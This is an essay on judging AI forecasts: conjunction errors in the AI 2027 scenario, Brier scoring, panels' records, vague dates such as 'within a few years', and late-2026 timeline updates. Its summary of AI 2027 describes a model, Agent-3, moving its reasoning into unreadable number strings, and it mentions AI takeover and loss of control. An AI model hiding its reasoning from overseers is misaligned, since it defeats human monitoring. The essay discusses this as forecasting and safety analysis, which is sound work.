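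Some psychologists think the students took "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist, but that can't explain another of the experiments, in which nobody saw both options. At a conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The first group's average was 0.14%. The second's was 0.47%, more than three times as high, presumably because the invasion supplied a reason for the break.

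In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that the story persuades readers through thriller technique where its forecasting doesn't. He cites the Linda experiment, in which people judged a detailed description more likely than a more general one that included it. He then supposes that the story needs eight unlikely things to happen, gives each a "generous" 5% chance, and multiplies them to get about 4 in 100 billion. He concludes that he is much more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

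Marcus's calculation depends on the assumption, made for simplicity, that the eight steps are independent. They clearly aren't, because further breakthroughs come more easily once machines have taken over AI research. Any future can be made to look impossible by dividing it into enough steps and ignoring the connections between them. Suppose the first step has a 5% chance, but each of the other seven has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The probability of all eight is then 0.4%, a hundred million times Marcus's figure.

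A better reply to the conjunction problem is that a scenario stands for a family of similar futures, so it doesn't have to come true exactly as told. In *AI 2027*, for instance, Agent-3 stops reasoning in English and passes itself long strings of numbers that people can't read. *AI 2027* notes that if this doesn't happen, something else might have the same effect, such as training models to think in a more compact artificial language. If each of the ten steps has a 90% chance of happening, and half the time when one fails something else has the same effect, then each effect has a 95% chance of occurring. The chance that the story ends in roughly the same place rises from 35% to about 60%.

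Writing down the steps also exposes the weak ones. The same passage goes on to cover the case where machines still think mostly in honest English when they automate AI research. Bad behaviour would then probably be much easier to notice, according to the passage, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". A company can act on that today by keeping its models' reasoning readable, which a probability of disaster alone wouldn't have suggested.

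Marcus also makes a sound point that doesn't depend on his arithmetic, which is that a delay in one step delays every step after it. He doubted that AI would be "great" at helping with AI research by the end of 2025. The writers' own grading partly supports him, since AI at that date helped a good deal with programming but less with the rest of the research. METR, the evaluation group, then estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled by October 2026, so the step came late but the delay did not invalidate the scenario.

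Readers therefore tend to think a detailed scenario is more likely than it is. Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in the first few weeks, and titotal reports seeing people base life decisions on the story. Someone who has prepared for OpenBrain, the scenario's leading company, may have no plans for a world with five equal companies, which is closer to the one that exists. Tversky and Kahneman found a partial remedy, which was to ask how many people out of a hundred fit each description instead of asking for percentages. The share who rated the more detailed description as more likely then fell from about two thirds to a quarter. A reader of a vivid scenario can likewise ask in how many of a hundred possible futures something like it happens.

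### Scoring a probability

A probability lets a forecaster be honest about doubt and lets other people weigh a risk against what it would take to avoid it. However, it is hard to tell whether the probability is accurate, because a single outcome can't show this, as with a 30 percent chance of rain.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Carlini tests it with a questionnaire of about 30 questions on the future of AI. Half ask for the probability of an event, and the others ask for a range that the reader is 90% sure will contain the answer. A calibrated reader should find about one answer in ten outside their ranges, but most people who try this find many more.

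The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, combines calibration with how much the forecaster knows. Count an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Suppose ten companies each promise to release a new model by June, and eight of them do:

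| Forecast for every company | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 × 0.25 ÷ 10 | 0.25 |
| 80% | (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) ÷ 10 | 0.16 |
| 99% | (8 × 0.0001 + 2 × 0.9801) ÷ 10 | 0.20 |

The forecaster who said 99% was on the right side of 50% as often as the one who said 80%, but received a heavy penalty for two confident mistakes. The one who said 80% was perfectly calibrated but didn't distinguish the companies that delivered from those that didn't. A forecaster who gave 95% to each of the eight that delivered and 5% to each of the two that didn't would have scored 0.0025.

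### How panels have done on AI

The most thorough check so far comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters (people with outstanding records of forecasting world events) and 80 experts, many of them specialists in particular risks. In 2025 the institute graded the forecasts on questions that had been settled by then.

The superforecasters and the experts both badly underestimated AI progress. Four of the questions were about three tests of language models and the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the superforecasters gave the results that occurred a 9.7% chance, and the experts gave them 24.6%. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems achieved this in July 2025. The 2.3% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.95,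 which is worse than the 0.25 a forecast of 50% would have received.

An earlier contest had a similar result. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict the best AI score on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. They expected about 13%, and the actual score was 50%.

The results for 2025 don't support simply adjusting every forecast towards faster progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey taken at the start of that year. Respondents expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to reach 88% by December, but it reached only 81%. The same respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

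A handful of questions can't establish anyone's calibration, particularly when one surprise settles several of them together. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, count the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. They also note that rewording a question about when AI will match people can move experts' answers by ten to fifteen years. (Language models drafted most of the RAND text and people checked it.)

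### The dispute over probabilities in policy

If panels struggle to predict next year's test scores, their estimates of the risk of catastrophe deserve even more suspicion. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that probabilities of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy.

Narayanan and Kapoor look for something that could justify a probability of extinction by AI and find only personal judgement, which they regard as guesswork given false precision. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of similar drivers, but no set of past cases resembles extinction by AI. There is also no theory of AI comparable to the laws of motion, which astronomers use with a count of asteroids to calculate the chance of a strike.

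Good forecasters make judgements of this sort about elections and wars, and their records show that these judgements are useful. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such a record is very little evidence of skill at forecasting rare events. In the 2022 tournament, the typical superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the typical expert put it at 3%. If people survive the century, the first forecast will get a Brier score of about 0.00001 and the second 0.0009. Scores on ordinary questions vary by hundreds of times that difference, so a forecaster could be wrong by a factor of eight about every rare disaster and barely worsen their overall score. Accuracy on the settled questions was also unrelated to how worried people were about extinction, so the institute could not use it to decide whom to believe.

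Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts what people may build owes them reasons they can examine, and that a private hunch is not such a reason, even when it is stated as a percentage. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, such as strengthening defences against cyberattacks. Similarly, titotal advises individuals to choose plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and to avoid those that would fail badly if the forecast were wrong.

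One reply is that a decision implies a judgment of probability even when nobody states a number. A government that turns down an expensive precaution has acted as if the risk were too small to justify the cost. It may as well state its estimate so that others can dispute it. Choosing a robust plan also requires judging probabilities, because no plan is robust against everything and somebody has to decide which possibilities are likely enough to plan for.

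This reply is sound, but an unreliable probability can still be good enough for a decision, which usually depends only on whether the probability is above some threshold. Suppose a measure costs a hundredth of the loss it would prevent. It is worth paying for if the chance of the loss is above 1%, so the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% lead to opposite decisions, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has a good way to choose between them. If the measure costs a thousandth of the loss, both estimates justify it, and the eightfold difference between them doesn't matter.

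Another reply is to tie the distant question to nearer ones. For McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about which events would change their minds on extinction, and turned the answers into 75 questions that somebody will be able to mark. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely some of the events were and how far each would move them. Take a forecaster who puts the risk at 3%. She thinks a certain warning sign has a 10% chance of appearing by 2030, and that she would then raise her estimate to 12%. To be consistent, she must lower it to 2% if the sign doesn't appear:

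0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 2% = 3%

Questions that resolve by 2030 were, on average, nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. That is encouraging, though the popular questions provided little information to begin with. Even the best question, about AI causing deaths on a large scale and people responding poorly, supplied only about 6% of the information that a perfect indicator would. The method also can't show that 3% was a sensible starting point. But it does commit people in advance to changing their minds, which most participants in this debate have not done.

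Sarma and colleagues agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that planners shouldn't build policy around a single number, but they draw a different lesson, that planners should treat AI forecasts the way defence ministries treat possible wars. Ministries prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its odds, choosing contingencies that are plausible, serious and badly covered by existing plans. Sarma and colleagues also point out that a 20% chance of an event is of little help to an official who can't tell whether any available action would change that probability. Two forecasts, one assuming that a proposed law passes and one assuming that it doesn't, would be more useful.

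### The sample claim in each form

The words "history shows" in the sample claim give a reason for a prediction and aren't part of one, so they don't belong in a specific forecast, a probability or a scenario. The rest of the claim needs some revision before it fits any of these forms.

A specific forecast has to be about speed, because "in charge" has no agreed test. At ten thousand times human speed, a machine would finish the average GDPval office assignment in 2.4 seconds, so the forecast could be: "By 31 December 2029, a machine on public sale will complete the published GDPval tasks in an average of 2.4 seconds each, and graders will rate its work at least as good as the expert's in half of all comparisons." This would help a bank whose staff check machine-written payment orders before they go out. Staff couldn't keep up with machines that fast, and automatic limits might take three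 years to build, so the bank has to decide now whether to start. If it starts and the machines still take a minute per task at the end of 2029, it will have spent the money too early and will know that it overestimated their speed.

For the probability, one of the questions in McCaslin and colleagues gives a usable meaning for "in charge". The question is whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will have done at least one of several things, such as keeping 5% of adult citizens from voting in a national election or freezing the assets of 1% of the population for over a year. A forecaster might, to take an illustrative figure, put the chance at 2%. Given the panels' record, that estimate could be several times too high or too low. A finance ministry could still use it to decide whether to keep enough trained staff to run benefit payments by hand. If keeping those staff costs a thousandth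 of what a year of frozen payments would, the ministry should pay for them whether the true chance is 0.5% or 5%.

The scenario might begin in the spring of 2029, when the same ministry lets a few thousand copies of a model draft the budget. Officials have a week to check a budget that would once have taken them a year to write. They find no mistakes in the first two budgets, and by the third they check only the summary. Then a court rules that one of the cuts is illegal and parliament wants it reversed by Friday, but the last person who understood the old spreadsheets has retired. Events are unlikely to follow this exact sequence, but the ministry could act it out in an afternoon with the people who would be involved, and find out who is allowed to stop the system and whether they know how.

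## Judging "within a few years" and other vague dates

The only date in the sample claim is "within a few years". This is a timing hedge, a vague time expression attached to a prediction, which lets a speaker be definite about what will happen while committing to very little about when. One listener may take it to mean two years and sell a business, while another may take it to mean nine and do nothing, and the speaker can later agree with whichever of them turns out to be right. If the claim had a fixed date, such as 31 December 2029, a bank could plan around it, and anyone could check the next day whether the forecast had come true.

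### Centuries, decades and "soon"

Chalmers defines the timing words in his argument for an intelligence explosion, and the periods are much longer than most readers would guess. He argues that human-level AI will exist "before long", by which he means within centuries. AI that surpasses the most intelligent human will come "soon after", which means within decades. Superintelligence, which he defines as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse, will follow within decades of that.

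David Chalmers chose long periods so that his conclusion would hold even if progress was slow. He also allowed for "defeaters", such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research. In 2010, he guessed that human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100, though he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

Hanson replied that such a weak claim hardly needs an argument, because it follows from ordinary growth. He wrote that for many mental tasks, civilisation is already as far beyond our ancestors of 100,000 years ago as they were beyond a mouse. IQ scores in rich countries have risen by about three points a decade for roughly a century. If growth also speeds up again, as it did with farming and industry, a few centuries should be enough to produce something that fits Chalmers's description.

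Chalmers answered that Hanson had ignored "the crucial temporal element". Three IQ points a decade comes to 90 points in 300 years. That would produce people smarter than anyone alive, but not nearly as far above us as we are above mice. The cultural growth Hanson described took 100,000 years, and Chalmers saw no argument for expecting as much again in 300 years.

Hanson did give an argument, based on a pattern of past eras that each grew 67 to 100 times faster than the one before. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, suggest testing such a pattern by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. The ancient Greeks might have begun a slower industrial revolution, or a Europe with little coal might have begun one later. If accidents like these could have changed the dates and speeds of past revolutions, the pattern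 is an unreliable guide to the next one. So Chalmers was right that the timing adds something to his claim, even when "soon" means decades.

Hanson made a better point about power in *When Is “Soon”?*. Chalmers worried that superintelligent machines would be so much more powerful than people that they would have little reason to respect human law. Hanson objected that this gap opens only if the machines arrive suddenly. He imagined the next 300 years bringing as much change as the last 100,000, but gradually, with each generation living somewhat faster than its parents. Our distant descendants would be far more powerful than we are, but each generation would deal mainly with its neighbours, who would be roughly its equals, so the old ways of settling conflicts between generations could still work. They might not work against a machine that unexpectedly took over the world from a basement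 in one weekend, and Hanson accused Chalmers of relying on that case while claiming to discuss rapid growth in general.

The weak point in this reply is that people already alive wouldn't speed up. At Hanson's imagined pace, each calendar year would bring about 333 years' worth of change, so somebody with thirty years left to live would see 10,000 years' worth. Hanson anticipated the objection and asked whether conflict between generations would become unmanageable if a tiny fraction of each generation had itself preserved in plastic and woke up among much later ones. Presumably it wouldn't, but those few would depend on the goodwill of strangers, as would everyone now alive if growth were very fast.

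Hanson concluded from the exchange that calling something "soon" is informative only in comparison with some other process. This holds regardless of who was right about power. If a doctor says that a cancer will kill you soon, you would want to know whether that means before somebody finds a cure, or before your children have grown up. Hanson wrote that he might not mind the cancer progressing ten times faster than expected if the other processes went a hundred times faster.

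### Sooner than what?

A 45-year-old payroll clerk who would need three years to retrain as an electrician has enough time if machines take over payroll in five years, but not if they do so in eighteen months. A 63-year-old colleague would compare the same dates with her retirement. Either could use a forecast worded as "before you could finish retraining", but "within a few years" could mean eighteen months or five years.

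Lawmakers would compare "within a few years" with the time they need to pass a law, which depends partly on election dates that faster thinking can't change. After the crash of May 2010, American regulators needed only about a month to approve a pause in share trading, but they had supervised that market for decades. A law about machines that no agency yet inspects would probably take longer.

Progress in safety research is harder to predict because machines may speed it up too. Suppose AI doubles the pace at which companies build more capable models and also doubles the pace of research on controlling them. A dangerous model then arrives in half the time, but researchers will have finished as much safety work by then as they would have without AI's help. If AI speeds up only the building of models, they will have finished half as much. In a discouraging early sign, thezvi noted in *AI #194*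 in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If that is typical of other models, a forecast in calendar years understates the problem, because safety research is also falling behind the building of more capable models.

### What a yearly chance implies

Even between people who agree completely about the risk, "a few years" hides a wide range. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening in each year, if it hasn't happened already. The chance that it comes within n years is

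1 − 0.8ⁿ

| Years | Chance that the event has happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 7 | 79% |
| 10 | 89% |

Two people with the same expectations might argue about the chance that something will happen "within a few years" before noticing that they only read the phrase differently. One who takes "a few" to mean two would put the chance at 36%, and one who takes it to mean seven would put it at 79%.

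The same forecast can also produce several different dates, and a journalist could report any of them as "the prediction". The most likely single year is the next one, at 20%. The second year's chance is only 16%, because the event can happen then only if it didn't happen in the first. The chance that the event has already happened reaches 50% early in the fourth year, and the average arrival is in the fifth.

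In practice nobody knows the yearly chance. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to two possibilities: a fast world, where the event has a 40% chance each year, and a slow world, where the chance is 5%. Three years then go by without the event. That was fairly unlikely in the fast world and quite likely in the slow one, so she should now lean towards the slow world:

fast: 0.5 × 0.6³ = 0.108

slow: 0.5 × 0.95³ ≈ 0.429

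chance of the fast world: 0.108 ÷ (0.108 + 0.429) ≈ 20%

Her forecast for the following three years should fall as well:

| Uneventful years so far | Chance of the fast world | Chance of the event in the next three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 46% |
| 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 2 | 29% | 33% |
| 3 | 20% | 27% |
| 5 | 9% | 20% |

A speaker who says "within three years" in 2026 and repeats it in 2027, 2028 and 2029 never has to explain a miss, because each repetition makes the deadline a year later. A listener can prevent this by writing down the date the prediction expires. "Within three years", said in December 2026, expires in December 2029.

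It can be reasonable to keep predicting "within a few years" as the years pass. If the yearly chance were known to be 20%, the way physicists know the chance that a radioactive atom will decay, three years without the event would be no reason to change the forecast. Nobody knows the rate for AI that well, so quiet years are some evidence that the rate is lower than the forecaster thought. New evidence could outweigh them, for example if models improved much faster than expected. A forecaster who keeps the same window should be able to name that evidence.

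Listeners can make the opposite mistake and treat one quiet year as a refutation. thezvi warns that if 2027 passes without upheaval, some people will say everyone who thought it possible has been discredited. He compares this with the 2016 American election, when Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 29% chance and others were 99% sure of Hillary Clinton. If Clinton had won, someone who had trusted both forecasts equally should have shifted only to about 58 to 42 in favour of the more confident one. Now suppose one forecaster gives an AI milestone a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 and another gives it 5%. Someone who trusts them equally should shift to about 70 to 30 in favour of the second if the milestone doesn't arrive, and to 92 to 8 in favour of the first if it does.

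### What listeners hear

Words for probability cause as much trouble as words for time. In March 1951 American intelligence analysts warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials in charge, told a colleague at the State Department that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the colleague, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the analysts who had agreed on the wording what odds each had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

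In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent proposed fixing the meanings of a few words for likelihood. "Probable" would mean about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" about 93%, give or take six. Some analysts, whom he called the poets, resisted because they thought numbers would imply false precision.

Defining vague terms helps less than one might hope. The UN climate panel uses "very likely" to mean a chance above 90%. In 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues reported that people reading the panel's sentences typically took the phrase to mean a good deal less, even with the panel's definitions in front of them. Their readings were closer to the panel's meaning when the sentence gave the number next to the words.

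The number people understand by "a few" depends on context. In the early 1980s the psychologist Hans Hörmann found that people imagine more people when they read of "a few people" in front of a city hall than in front of a hut. "A few years" may vary in the same way. An engineer who works to quarterly deadlines might take it to mean two years, and a pension manager eight. But the experiments on probability words are much more extensive, and Hörmann's result doesn't establish an exact number of years.

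Speakers have an incentive to be vague, which the psychologists Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster studied in 1995. They asked people to choose between two answers to a question about how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. One answer was "140 to 150" and the other was "50 to 300". The true number was 159, so only the wide range was correct, but about nine in ten people preferred the narrow one. In Yaniv and Foster's model, listeners weigh an error against the width of the range:

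penalty = |truth − midpoint| ÷ width + a × ln(width)

The number a measures how much listeners dislike wide answers. When a is 1, the narrow answer has a penalty of 3.7 and the wide one 5.6. People will accept a near miss to get a more informative answer.

A forecaster who honestly gives a range of forty years sounds less useful than one who names a year and gets it wrong. A vague date like "within a few years" lets a forecaster avoid choosing between the two. It sounds as informative as a narrow range at first, but the forecaster can stretch it into a wide one if the event is late.

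A prediction with a precise date is still hard to judge if its probability is vague. Anthropic has written that "we expect" powerful AI to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* asks what probability the company had in mind, since "we expect" sounds like more than 50%. Its writer expected the prediction to be clearly false by the middle of 2027. In that case, Anthropic will have been badly wrong if it meant 90%, but only somewhat unlucky if it meant 55%.

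### The record of dated predictions

Chalmers lists four dates that earlier writers had given. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and Yudkowsky a singularity by 2021, and both were wrong. Vinge's range for greater-than-human intelligence runs to 2030, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, writing in 2005, expected human-level AI by the same year. Both predictions could still come true. Chalmers himself may have expected human-level AI too late, since he would have been surprised to see it within thirty years, a period that ends in 2040.

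Armstrong and colleagues used a collection of 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The dates showed no sign of converging. Leaving out those beyond 2100, the typical spread around the average was about the same for experts (26 years) as for everyone else (27 years). More than a third of the predictions placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Predictions whose date had already passed followed the same pattern as those still open, as one would expect if each generation of forecasters had predicted human-level AI about the same number of years ahead.

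They also tested a less charitable theory, which Kevin Kelly had named the Maes-Garreau law, that people predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The data did not support it.

Part of the explanation is a lack of feedback. People become good at judgements when they soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do, but somebody who predicts AI in 25 years may have retired before finding out. Credentials don't make up for this. In 1955 four leading scientists proposed a two-month summer study at Dartmouth College, which they thought could bring a significant advance on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues consider this the prediction of its day that looked most reliable, since the four had built working machines and had broken the problem into sensible parts, but it was badly wrong. Ten years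 later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, correctly predicted that the optimism of the time would fade.

How far to trust a date also depends on the kind of work involved. Armstrong and colleagues separate "grind", where enough effort reliably gets a result, from "insight", which requires a new idea. Managers can predict fairly well when grind will be finished. For insight, Armstrong and colleagues gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis and asked how anyone could predict when it would be solved. Alpöge and Claude proved it twelve years later, in November 2026, and few people had expected such results. *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving an open mathematical problem of the rank of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI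 published its model's solution to one of them, the Navier-Stokes problem, in September 2026.

Surveys of this kind don't always put the predicted date the same distance ahead. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, remark that predictions tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so" no matter when people are asked. They then polled 549 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 answered. The median year for even odds of machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person was 2040, about 27 years ahead. But they also report a 2006 vote at a Dartmouth conference, where about four in five participants thought machines would take more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it.

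The median answer in their survey was 2040 but the mean was 2081, so the choice of summary again makes a large difference. A few respondents chose very distant years, which pulled the mean later without moving the median, and nobody could choose a year before 2012 to offset them.

Short-range predictions are easier to grade. Jessica Taylor, who posts on LessWrong as jessicata, collects AI predictions every year and marks those that have fallen due. Of the eleven she marked for 2025, eight overestimated AI progress and one, her own, underestimated it. Among the overestimates, Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human, and another forecaster had predicted a score of 75% on a hard examination where the best model reached 37.2%. Taylor points out that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect a lot from it.

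Todd looked at the 18 months to October 2026 and found the opposite. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and experts had underestimated it less. Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In August 2025 he forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Only the leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic, and not by much. Todd estimated that what they promised in six months took between six and 18 months.

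These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because the samples differ. jessicata's is mostly people who volunteered a bold claim, while Todd's is largely panels that were asked for forecasts. Some of the failures she recorded were also predictions that came true late. One forecaster had given a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, and OpenAI published its Navier-Stokes solution the following September. The prediction was false, but a reader who added a year to it would have been better prepared than one who ignored it for missing its date.

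### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, gives dates for carefully defined milestones. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for software. A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI that a company would choose over the best human research team in the world. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project has revised its dates several times in one year, and the table gives the dates by which Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland gave each milestone a 50% chance of being reached.

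| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change to coding agents improving faster than expected. The November change is larger than it looks, because the last row is for a more demanding milestone. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows the work down. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028.

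Their biggest reason was METR's report on Anthropic. They calculate that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7, which they had given less than a 4% chance in even their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier. They then extended recent trends in several ways and got dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the methods start from data about Anthropic. An error in METR's estimate or in the company's own surveys would affect several of them together.

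One can see how sensitive such dates are in a simple model from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The model assumes that u − 1 doubles at a steady rate. In August Kokotajlo put u at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the value needed for an Automated Coder at 20. So u − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings

4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months, which gives May 2028

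With a doubling time of three and a half months, the date becomes November 2027. If u started at 1.2, the date would be May 2029. That value is the top of the range in a METR study, and METR itself thinks the range was too low. Reasonable people could choose any of these inputs.

The forecasters' ranges reflect this doubt better than their medians do. In August Kokotajlo was 80% sure that an Automated Coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. "Within a few years" describes Kokotajlo's range well enough, but it leaves out most of Lifland's. Yaniv and Foster's evidence suggests that few listeners would welcome a 43-year range.

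Newspapers have confused forecasters' most likely year with their median. When *AI 2027* appeared, its writers considered 2027 the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved to the end of 2030. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes the Guardian, the Independent and others for comparing the old most likely year with a new median, which made the delay look about a year longer than it was. Some also mistook results based on Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's opinion.

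A reader who commented on that article made the same mistake. He took 2029 as Kokotajlo's year for AGI and 2030 as his year for a superhuman coder, and asked how a machine that can do everything could come before one that can only program. The AI Futures Project replied that 2029 was the most likely year for AGI, while 2030 was the median for a superhuman coder. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year is usually earlier than the median, as in the example with a 20% yearly chance.

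Kokotajlo's revisions don't amount to a moving window, because the wait he predicted got shorter as the date approached. By Lifland's reconstruction, his median for AGI was about 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020. From late 2020 to January 2026 it stayed between 2027 and 2030, even as more than five years passed. When progress seemed slow in 2025, he moved his median later.

Other people who follow the subject closely think the November forecasts go too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even among people who worry about AI takeover, most expect the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.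 Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the more basic objection that benchmarks contain tidy tasks a computer can mark, while data from inside OpenAI and Google show machines managing much shorter tasks in real work. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* had projected. Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, hasn't released comparable detail, so outsiders can't tell whether the same is true there.

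A much larger disagreement remains with the panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. In April and May 2026, the institute asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens this century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. This milestone isn't obviously harder than matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so the definitions can't account for a gap of about twenty years. Assuming that it happens this century should also make the panel's dates earlier, because it excludes later ones. Some of the gap may arise because the panel answered before the autumn's results in mathematics and METR's report, and because the AI Futures Project assumes that companies go as fast as they can. But much of it seems to be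 a disagreement about how quickly AI that excels at coding and research would come to excel at everything else.

Milestones differ even more in ordinary conversation. thezvi lists several things people may mean by "timelines", among them the arrival of a certain ability, the point after which human decisions can't change the outcome, a visible takeover, and everyone's death. Lifland wrote in November that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon pointed out that some people use such phrases to mean extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence. The phrase "in charge" in the sample claim is also ambiguous, and a listener would have to ask for a separate date for it.

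thezvi's practical advice is to distrust any plan that needs more time than 2027 allows, and equally any plan that fails if 2027 turns out to be quiet. A bank that followed it would start building its automatic payment limits now, and would check that it could still afford them if the fast machines arrived in 2035.
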